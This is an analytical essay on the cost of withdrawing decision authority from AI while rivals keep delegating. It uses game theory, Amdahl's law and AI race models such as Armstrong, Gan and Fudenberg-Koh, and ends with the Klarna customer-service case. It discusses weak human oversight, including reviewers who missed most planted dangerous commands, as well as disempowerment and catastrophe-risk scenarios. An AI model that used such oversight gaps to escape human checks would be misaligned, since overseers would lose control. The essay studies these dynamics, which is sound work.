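# Withdrawing Authority from AI While Rivals Keep Delegating: The Competitive Cost and How to Reduce It

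## What withdrawing authority from AI means, and why rivals matter

Companies, armed forces and governments let AI systems make a growing number of decisions that people used to make, such as which supplier gets an order or which code goes into a product. Delegated authority is the right an organisation gives an AI system to decide or act without a person's prior approval. Withdrawal, or revocation, means taking back some or all of that right so that people again make or approve the decisions, though the AI may still advise. An organisation may want this because the system makes expensive mistakes or because nobody on the staff can explain its choices any longer. But if its rivals keep delegating, it may become slower, poorer or less secure than they are. That relative loss is the competitive penalty, and fear of it can keep an organisation delegating when it would rather stop.

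A retail chain could hand over ordering to AI in four stages. At first, the AI recommends suppliers and quantities, and a human buyer places every order. Next, the AI writes each order and sends it once a buyer approves. In the third stage, the AI sends each order after two hours unless a buyer vetoes it. Finally, the AI orders alone, and the buyers read a log of what it bought. Delegated authority in the strict sense starts at the third stage, because the AI can then spend money without a person acting first.

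Engineers have drawn up such ladders for decades; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so the same model with the same tools could run at any of the five levels. The retail chain can therefore withdraw authority without using a weaker AI, by making the same software wait for approval again before it orders.

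The chain also doesn't have to take back all the authority it has delegated. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which counts the transfer of responsibility and accountability as part of delegation along with authority, calls for tighter limits on irreversible acts, such as a financial trade, than on drafting an email. The chain could take back authority over only the contracts it cannot cancel and let the AI keep placing the weekly order for paper towels.

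### Formal and real authority

A right to decide gives someone little control if she always accepts what others propose. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects, and each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. An informed boss picks the project she likes best. An uninformed boss can still overrule the subordinate, but she accepts his proposal because choosing a project without information could turn out much worse.

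If the boss learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate's proposal settles a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of all decisions. Now let the subordinate be an AI with usable data on nine orders in ten, and the boss a buyer with time to examine one in ten. The buyer formally decides every order at the approval stage, but really decides only 10% of them, while the AI's proposal settles 81%. Neither knows enough to act on the other 9%. Aghion and Tirole point out that overload and urgency lower *E* further. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can also acquire real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the sign-off.

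Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. The 97% proves little by itself, since most of the requests are harmless. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Paid testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and fewer as sessions grew longer. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it sells the product and used the results to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. Still, the results fit the model of the overloaded boss, and the rejected plans suggest that people do use their authority when the question is large enough to be worth reading.

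*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation by behaviour. It occurs when someone adopts an AI's output into a consequential decision with little checking, so a company can delegate without anyone having granted the AI authority. The stricter definition, based on who holds the right to decide, is easier to write into a rule, but it misses cases where the AI still decides in practice. A chain that moves its AI from veto back to approval has withdrawn formal authority, but the AI will go on settling most of the orders unless the chain also gives its buyers the time and information to refuse.

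### How withdrawal differs from abstaining, pausing and shutting down

Withdrawing authority from an AI agent can be quick in law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes revoking that authority as "how a principal terminates an agency relationship at common law". But an organisation that has revoked authority is in a different position from one that never delegated it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its guidance on automation that operators who are less actively involved may respond more slowly in an emergency and, over the long term, lose knowledge and skills.

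Delegating decisions to AI reduces people's effort as well as their skill. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an employee who works beside an AI. Suppose the AI finds the employer's best option 80% of the time, and that option is worth half as much to the employee as her own favourite. Under the paper's simplest assumption about the cost of effort, she informs herself in 20% of cases if the AI has authority to decide, 60% if she has it, and 100% if there is no AI. Returning authority to her therefore restores much of her effort but not all of it, because she can still fall back on the AI's advice. The model does not include forgotten skills, which take longer to recover.

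Pausing concerns the building of new AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The Pacing the Frontier statement of September 2026 also concerns the speed of development. Neither would have taken decisions away from systems already in use. In the model of two competing AI firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a pause leaves existing capabilities in place, and they continue to generate risk if they have advanced further than safety. Conversely, the retail chain can take back its purchasing while AI laboratories work as fast as they like.

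Shutting a system down removes its advice as well as its authority. At Feng and colleagues' observer level, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch, so a chain whose AI places orders at that level can stop all purchasing or none of it. To withdraw authority in the sense used here, the chain needs a way to block the AI's orders while keeping its recommendations.

### The cost of switching back and the competitive penalty

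The chain that withdraws will have to hire or retrain buyers, rewrite its software and perhaps pay to end its contract with the AI's supplier. It would have these costs even if it had no competitors, but it could also lose sales because a rival still lets an AI place orders. For example, the rival's AI might reorder a popular toy at three in the morning, while the chain's buyers are asleep, and the rival might then sell to the chain's customers for a week.

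The internal cost of switching back is whatever a company would still bear if all its competitors withdrew the same authority on the same day. The rest is the competitive penalty. Some costs belong partly to each. All the chains would have to pay their new buyers, for instance, but a chain that is the only one paying them may be unable to raise its prices to cover the wages. An agreement among rivals can therefore remove the penalty but not internal costs such as retraining.

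### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose the chain, A, has one rival, B. Both let an AI order stock on its own, and each must choose whether to withdraw that authority. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first. Both chains do better if both withdraw than if both keep delegating, for example because two AI buyers competing for the same stock bid up its price. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

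| | B withdraws | B keeps delegating |
|---|---|---|
| A withdraws | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A keeps delegating | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B withdraws, A gets 5 by delegating and 3 by withdrawing. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by withdrawing. A does better by delegating whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had withdrawn.

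Changing one payoff turns the game into an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. A chain that keeps delegating alone now gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because its customers distrust it or its insurer charges more.

| | B withdraws | B keeps delegating |
|---|---|---|
| A withdraws | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A keeps delegating | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A would now withdraw if it were sure that B would withdraw, and delegate if it were sure that B would delegate. Mutual withdrawal and mutual delegation are therefore both stable. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's withdrawing. A's average payoff is 3*p* from withdrawing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from delegating, so A should withdraw once *p* exceeds one half. The threshold depends on the payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a race between states to build superintelligence as a game of this type, with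 payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds one ninth.

In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* is high enough to make withdrawing the better choice for A. Delegating gains A 2 points over withdrawing if B withdraws and 1 point if B does not, so A has slightly more reason to delegate when it expects B to withdraw. The payoffs have to change. A fine of 2.5 on any chain that delegates would be enough, because delegating would then bring 2.5 against a rival that withdraws and −1.5 against one that does not, less than withdrawing in both cases. Repetition can replace an outside enforcer, because each side can punish today's delegation tomorrow. But as Oye (1985) stresses in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, this reciprocity relies on being able to tell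 cooperation from defection.

Cooperation in the assurance game depends mainly on trustworthy information. Katzke and Futerman note that verification doesn't change the payoffs, but removes the reason to cheat by ensuring that cheating will be seen. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) lists ordinary reasons trust can fail even in this game. The other side may misunderstand the situation or suspect that somebody else is unreliable, and a government cannot bind its successors. He also finds that reducing the loss from being betrayed helps. If the chain that withdraws alone gets 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold for *p* falls from one half to one third.

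Which game rivals are playing depends partly on the facts, and the literature on AI races gives no single answer. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of a shared disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At moderate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, and add a case in which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard races to catch up.

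There may also be no dilemma. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both chose the unsafe option did better in each round than two who both chose the safe one. Only the risk of disaster, which built up over the whole race, could reverse this. Two safe players expected 59 points in total, and two unsafe players expected 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so joint safety was better only if the risk of disaster exceeded about 13%. All these models concern the development of AI, and a purchasing agent rarely threatens a catastrophe, but the same comparison applies. If both chains are better off with AI buyers, even after counting the AI's mistakes, neither has a reason to want a joint withdrawal.

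Governments can decide to compete because of what they already believe about a rival, before they know the facts. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border, given that Russia might build one too. It recommended building after considering the cases where Britain built, Russia built or both built, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would.

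### What a firm, a military and a state stand to lose

A firm that withdraws authority from AI loses output, then customers, and, on the most pessimistic argument, is replaced by competitors that kept delegating. Anthropic reports that business customers who let its coding agent run with less approval complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose the setting themselves and may differ from the rest, so the figure is a rough guide to what a software company might give up. Most such losses build up over months, so a firm has time to notice them and delegate again.

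A military may not have that time. Withdrawing authority from AI slows its decisions, and in a single engagement a small delay can cause a loss it cannot recover from. Jervis observes that a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does, while one that cannot must act on suspicion. American officials disagreed about how much danger their country could survive when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected such a lead to be catastrophic.

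A state risks its revenue, its armed forces and, in the extreme case, its sovereignty, which Jervis describes as the most a state can lose by cooperating with a rival that does not. How close a state is to losing its sovereignty depends on its geographic position. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an adversary to show its intentions before responding. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by the time it was sure of an adversary's intentions.

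## Calculating the penalty

On the most pessimistic view, an organisation that withdraws authority from AI eventually loses everything, because organisations that keep delegating take its place. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect decision-makers everywhere to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who give in to displace those who resist. They argue that a company that keeps strict human oversight would fall behind because AI will make faster and better decisions about investment and supply. A company can also copy an AI for the price of the computing, while a human expert needs years of training.

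*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) extends the argument to armed forces. It argues that a government that took AI out of its military would endanger the country, since its rivals' forces would outmatch its own. It adds that dependence on AI reinforces itself. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more of it to keep up, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes increasingly expensive.

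The theory behind this comes from biology. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies these conditions to AI agents, but they also fit the organisations that use the agents. Retail chains, for example, differ in how much they delegate to AI, they keep their methods from year to year and copy successful rivals, and those that delegate more may grow faster.

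Selection of this kind can take a long time. Suppose the chains that delegate start with half the market. They need 45 years to reach 90% if their sales grow 5% a year relative to everyone else's, and between five and six years if they grow 50% a year. So even if the argument is right about who wins in the end, a chain has to know the size of the yearly difference before it can tell whether withdrawal would ruin it.

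The argument also assumes that delegation performs better once the cost of checking and correcting the AI is included. Hendrycks makes this a condition, arguing that resisters lose out if AIs are highly skilled at the tasks in question. Rivals must also be able to exploit the difference. A chain whose AI restocks overnight takes customers from a slower chain only where shoppers can reach both. And the AI's failures must not cancel the gain. If delegating makes a chain grow 5% faster but brings a 5% chance each year of a mistake that bankrupts it, on average it does slightly worse than a chain that never delegated (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975).

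The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious than the selection argument. It finds that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", for instance by losing customers while they delay a release for more testing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, and that regulation can sometimes restrain such a race within one country but is less effective between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the national version of the argument, treating the claim that a country becomes more secure by racing ahead without safeguards as an assumption that needs evidence. Hendrycks himself accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the selection, because selection depends on competition.

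### How much speed a withdrawal costs

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the time saved by speeding up one part of a job. If a job needs 100 hours of human work and an AI does a share *f* of it, *s* times faster than people would, the whole job takes 100 × [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*] hours. If the AI works 20 times faster and does 99% of the job, people spend 1 hour and the AI spends 4.95, for a total of 5.95 hours. If people take back nine percentage points, leaving the AI with 90%, the job takes 14.5 hours. The table compares this with taking back nine percentage points of a job that was only half delegated.

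| AI's share of the work | Hours if AI is 20 times faster | Hours if AI is 200 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 41% | 52.5 to 61.05 (1.16 times slower) | 50.25 to 59.2 (1.18 times slower) |
| From 99% to 90% | 5.95 to 14.5 (2.4 times slower) | 1.5 to 10.45 (7 times slower) |

With the AI that is 20 times faster, both withdrawals add the same 8.55 hours, because people now spend nine hours on work that the AI did in 27 minutes. That is a small addition to a 52.5-hour job but more than doubles a six-hour one, so the penalty is larger the later withdrawal comes, even if nobody has forgotten how to do the work. A faster AI greatly increases the penalty for late withdrawal but hardly changes the penalty for early withdrawal.

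These figures are close to a worst case because they assume that people redo all the work they take back, although withdrawal only requires them to make or approve the decisions. Suppose the AI still does 99% of the job, and people spend a tenth as long approving the nine points as they would have spent doing them. Approval then adds 0.9 hours, the job takes 6.85 hours, and the slowdown falls from 2.4 times to 1.15 times. This saving is real only if a tenth of the time is enough to judge the work. Otherwise, the approvers have formal authority without real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms. Approval also delays the job by more than the review time if the work waits overnight for someone to open it.

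A company can also pay more people to shorten the delay. If three people share the nine hours, the job takes 8.5 hours instead of 14.5. The penalty is then mostly wages, which a profitable company may find easier to bear than delay.

A slower task need not slow the whole organisation by as much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. If a company halves the share of its computing power devoted to research, the period lasts 22.1 months, or 23% longer. The delay is this small because the company's stock of computers keeps growing and because, in the model, a company has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace. A withdrawal that halved one input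 to research might therefore reduce speed by much less than half. If all other work had to wait for the decisions that people took back, the slowdown could be as large as Amdahl's law predicts.

### How long a lead lasts

An organisation that is ahead can move more slowly than its rivals for a while without being overtaken. Its lead, *L*, is the number of months its nearest rival needs to reach the leader's current position. Suppose the leader withdraws authority from its AI and then moves at a fraction *r* of the rival's pace. After *t* months, the rival has made *t* months of progress, and the leader is at *L* + *rt*, measured from the rival's starting point. The rival catches up when *t* = *L* + *rt*, which happens after *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

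A leader that is three months ahead keeps its lead for three months if it stops completely, six months if it slows to half its rival's pace, and 30 months if it slows to 90%. The same formula applies to the Amdahl figures. If the leader takes back nine percentage points of a job that is 99% delegated, it slows to 41% of its old pace, and a three-month lead lasts about five months. If it takes back nine points of a half-delegated job, it slows to 86%, and the lead lasts 21 months. Both results assume that the leader and its rival were equally fast before the change and that this job sets the pace for everything else.

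A temporary withdrawal uses up only part of the lead. If the leader works at half pace for two months, its lead shrinks from three months to two, and it can then delegate again. An organisation that is already behind falls half a month further behind for every month it works at half pace.

The formula assumes both paces are constant, which is doubtful. A follower can often copy what the leader has published, so it gains quickly at first and slows down as it catches up. Progress may also accelerate. In Gan's full-speed case, AI capability takes about 15 months to get halfway up its scale and only three months to cover the rest. A three-month lead would then be a small gap in capability at the beginning but about half the scale at the end.

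A leader also has to know what its lead is worth. In the same model, companies compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. A year's head start multiplies its odds against each rival by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all arrive together. A three-month head start gives it 38%, so losing that lead would lower its chance of winning by about five percentage points. Gan chose, rather than measured, how strongly the market rewards speed. He used the value at which the companies in his model would put half their computing into research, which is how he assumes they behave when racing.

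### Shared disasters and private failures

The benefit an organisation gets for accepting the penalty depends on who would suffer if its AI failed. Suppose five organisations each run an AI with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that ruins all five. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If withdrawing reduces an organisation's own risk to zero, the total risk falls to 7.8% when one organisation withdraws and to zero when all five do.

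The organisation that withdraws alone bears the whole penalty but still faces four-fifths of the risk. Its four rivals get the same reduction in risk without any penalty. If each AI could ruin only its owner, withdrawing would remove all of the organisation's 2% risk.

Even the drop to 7.8% assumes that the rivals do no more than before. If they take over the customers of the organisation that withdrew, and their risk grows in proportion to the work their AIs do, each of the four carries a risk of 2.5%. The total is then 9.6% again, so the withdrawal has moved the risk to the rivals without reducing it.

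### A break-even rule for withdrawing alone

Let *c* be the share of everything the organisation has to lose that the competitive penalty would take. If it keeps delegating, it keeps its full value with a probability of 0.98⁵. If it withdraws alone, it keeps the smaller value 1 − *c* with a probability of 0.98⁴. Withdrawing is better if

(1 − *c*) × 0.98⁴ > 0.98⁵, which simplifies to *c* < 2%.

The organisation faces the risks its rivals create even if it withdraws, so those risks cancel out. If *q* is the probability that its own AI ruins it, a self-interested organisation should withdraw alone when *c* is less than *q*. This holds whether or not the same disaster would also ruin others.

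Most AI failures are much smaller than that, and switching back has its own internal costs. Let *m* be the expected loss from ordinary mistakes that people would prevent, and *k* the cost of retraining, rewritten software and the like, both again as shares of what the organisation has to lose. For small values, the rule becomes

*c* + *k* < *q* + *m*.

The losses the AI causes, the risk of ruin, the cost of replacing the AI and the competitive penalty all have to cover the same period. Suppose a retail chain's AI wastes 3% of the company's value on bad orders and poses no risk of ruin, and replacing it with trained buyers would cost 1%. The chain should then withdraw the AI's authority, even if its rivals don't, as long as the competitive penalty stays below 2%.

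If all five organisations withdraw together, *c* falls to zero and the benefit grows, because each escapes the whole 9.6% risk. Each would therefore gain even if its internal costs reached 9% of its value. Suppose that an organisation loses 5% if it withdraws alone and gains 5% if it delegates alone. Leaving aside ordinary mistakes and internal costs, the five are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the penalty were 1%, each would withdraw regardless of what the others did, and they would need no agreement.

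States can face much larger values of *c*. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race could accept a risk of losing control above 10% to avoid falling behind. Under the rule, a government that expects to lose a fifth of everything it values by falling behind will run an AI with up to a 20% risk of disaster. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability of this at three in a million. Someone who applied the rule with Compton's threshold would have to think that falling behind would do almost no harm, or that losing humanity's future could not be measured on the same scale as losing a war.

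Gan's model applies the rule month by month. Each month of delay reduces the expected payoff of one of his three companies by 2.75%. Of this, 0.25% comes from receiving the payoff later and 2.5% from a lower chance of winning the contest. The company accepts the delay only if it lowers the risk from its own AI by at least as much. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, a running total in which 1% means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. Since each company creates a third of the total, it will wait a month only if the same delay by all three would cut the hazard by about 8.3%. Under a common rule, no company falls behind the others, so a cut of 0.25% is enough.

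Under those thresholds, racing companies pass through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, while companies under the common rule take 69 months and face a 6% probability. The 75% is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also works through a case that starts from 25%. The absolute numbers are only as reliable as these inputs. In the baseline, the contest explains 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. The rest comes from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. In the 25% case, the contest explains 44%.

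Delay has value in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime. If nobody learned anything during the extra months, slowing down would just prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems. A company that becomes slower by withdrawing authority from its AI should therefore be able to explain how it will use the extra time. One use could be to help the people who now make the decisions make better ones, though the model leaves out that benefit.

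Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, make a similar comparison with a different model. Two companies develop a technology, and each can stop for good. A company continues as long as further development increases its profits by a larger percentage than it adds in risk of a disaster that would end those profits. If another month brings 3% more profit and a 2% risk, it continues even if its rival has already stopped. When the risk is higher than the gain, it prefers to stop, but only if the rival stops too. In this model the more advanced company creates all the danger, so if two companies are equally advanced and only one stops, the risk does not fall. In the five-organisation example, withdrawing alone does reduce the risk, because each AI adds a danger of its own.

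### *Racing to the Precipice*

The break-even rule treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, but in a race, one competitor's caution changes what the others should do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

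A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes the winner.

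Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance at

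*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is 1 or more. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins and sets its safety at Δ/*e* (at most 1), where Δ is its lead over the second most capable team. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions further. The table gives the probability of disaster under these formulas for μ = 2.

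| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility raise the risk here. So does more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that an uninformed team lacks. But when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. And making all capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when there are two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5.

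### Reading safety as human authority

The variable *s* can stand for the authority that people keep, so withdrawing authority from AI means raising *s*. A team with a high *s* lets people make more of the decisions, moves more slowly and is less likely to cause a disaster. When capabilities are public, the leader can return authority to people only in proportion to its margin, Δ, and hostility between the teams reduces that amount. If the leader returns more, the second team has a reason to cut its own safety and try to win.

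This reading is inaccurate in several ways. Complete human authority does not guarantee complete safety. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse every dangerous command but missed most of them. People also make mistakes that an AI would not, so raising *s* beyond some point could make things worse.

The model also assumes the same penalty for every unit of safety. But by Amdahl's law, the first few percentage points of authority returned to humans in an almost fully automated process cause the largest proportional slowdown. Going from 1% human work to 10% makes the example job 2.4 times slower, while going from 50% to 59% slows it much less. A company that has automated nearly everything may therefore resist even a small withdrawal more strongly than the model predicts.

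The model is also hard to apply to a retail chain because its teams choose their level of safety only once, and the race then ends with one winner. A chain competes every week, can watch what its rivals do before it decides, and can give its AI the authority back after a bad month. If its AI fails, the chain itself bears most of the harm, whereas in the model the winner's failure ruins everyone.

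Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to two of the original assumptions: that the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory, and that only the winner can cause harm. They replace the first with a chance of winning that rises gradually with performance. They find that races decided by small advantages are more dangerous under most conditions, because cutting corners improves a team's chances more. When luck matters more, making capabilities public usually reduces the risk, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harder competition between teams that learn they are close. Businesses rarely win or lose a market on one small difference in speed, so the gradual version probably describes them better.

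The race is more dangerous when losing teams can also cause harm. Losers tend to be weaker teams that took bigger risks, and each team can leave some of the work of keeping everyone safe to the others. This is discouraging for withdrawal, because a leader that returns authority to people is still exposed to the AI of a rival that never had much chance of winning.

### What later race models add

In the original model, information about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous, and no team can watch the others and change course later. When rivals can react to each other, information can also help them cooperate. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each company see when the other stops. If companies see this immediately, one that stops when the risk has grown too high can count on its rival to do the same. If they find out too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops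 and disaster is certain. Learning faster can also do damage for a time, because a company can then wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops itself. The two results concern different information, since a retail chain that learns how good its rival's AI is may be tempted to race, while one that learns its rival has handed purchasing back to people has a reason to do the same.

A rival's response also depends on how far behind it is and how hostile it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that improve their knowledge of a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build, which is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A follower tends to hold back if it is far behind or not very hostile, but a hostile follower that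 is fairly close cuts corners on safety because it can win only by gambling. If that follower catches up, the shared risk falls. A leader considering withdrawal therefore cannot assume that a larger lead always makes its rival safer.

An experiment points the same way. Players in a race game devised by Domingos and Han chose between a safe move and an unsafe one. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the safe move advances a player by 1 and costs something, while the unsafe move advances the player by 1.5 and raises the chance of losing all of their own winnings at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a player who is always unsafe finishes an average of 4.5 steps ahead of one who is always safe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often, and players also responded to their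 opponent's last move. People took more risk under competition even though they alone would bear the loss. The stakes were modest, however, and a board of directors may behave differently.

Better technology can encourage people to take back less authority, an effect that *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls risk compensation. In one example with fairly low hostility, both states always deploy the strongest version they have if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Lowering the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Gan finds a weaker form of this effect. When he requires every company to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the companies also put more into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. Managers may likewise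 let an AI decide more if it makes fewer mistakes.

Like the older model, Gan's model predicts that more competitors make restraint harder. With two companies instead of three, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to 28 and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53%. With four, the period shortens to under 15 months and the probability rises to 81%. If only one company adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than if all three had slowed. If the prize were small compared with what each company would own anyway, the rivals would speed up in response to a modest slowdown.

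A leader can still gain by withdrawing alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, considers a leader whose rival always races. The leader can either race from the start or slow down until the rival catches up. In the paper's example of moderate risk, slowing down has a payoff of 0.3396 and racing 0.3448, so the leader races for an advantage of about 1.5%. When the risk is high enough, a leader that has not yet developed beyond what is safe does better by holding back for a while, even though it knows that its rival will use the time to close the gap.

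## Estimating the penalty for a commercial firm

To apply the break-even rule, a company needs a figure for the competitive penalty. It can estimate one from the cost of each task, the time customers wait, the cost of errors and the number of customers it loses. It has to compare people and the AI on the same mix of tasks, because an AI that is given all the easy questions will look cheaper and more accurate than the staff who answer the rest.

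Suppose the retail chain lets an AI settle complaints for $1 each, while a person would cost $6. Withdrawal would cost less than the $5 difference, because a quarter of the AI's customers come back and ask for a person, the AI grants more wrong refunds than people do, and one customer in 200 leaves over a bad answer that a person would not have given. Each lost customer costs the chain $400 in future profit. However, people are slower, and one customer in 1,000 leaves because of the wait.

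| Cost per complaint | AI decides | People decide |
|---|---|---|
| First handling | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Second contact, with a person | $1.50 | – |
| Extra wrong refunds | $0.50 | – |
| Customers lost over bad answers | $2.00 | – |
| Customers lost over the wait | – | $0.40 |
| Total | $5.00 | $6.40 |

The real difference is $1.40. The competitive penalty is smaller still if some of that cost would remain after every chain had withdrawn.

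The chain can also keep the AI as an adviser. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, a customer service agent used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now types a prompt instead. Overall handling time fell by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). If the chain's staff saved as much time, it would cost $2.16 for a person to handle a complaint. Leaving aside the price of the tool, human decisions would then cost about $2.60 per complaint and AI decisions about $4.

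Lost customers are the hardest item to estimate. The chain could withdraw the AI's authority in randomly chosen regions and compare sales there with sales in the other regions. Because its rivals would still be delegating, the trial would measure the penalty for acting alone. A short trial would miss customers who leave slowly.

### Companies that took authority back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed that its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within a month and did the work of 700 agents, as Gizmodo recounts. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with lower quality, Fortune (2025) reported. He promised that customers could always reach a person.

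Klarna's withdrawal was narrow. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot with remote workers who, Siemiatkowski hoped, would replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already used through outside contractors. So people had never stopped answering customers. The chatbot lost only the power to give the final answer to someone who wanted a human. According to Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*, Klarna called the pilot "not a step back from automation".

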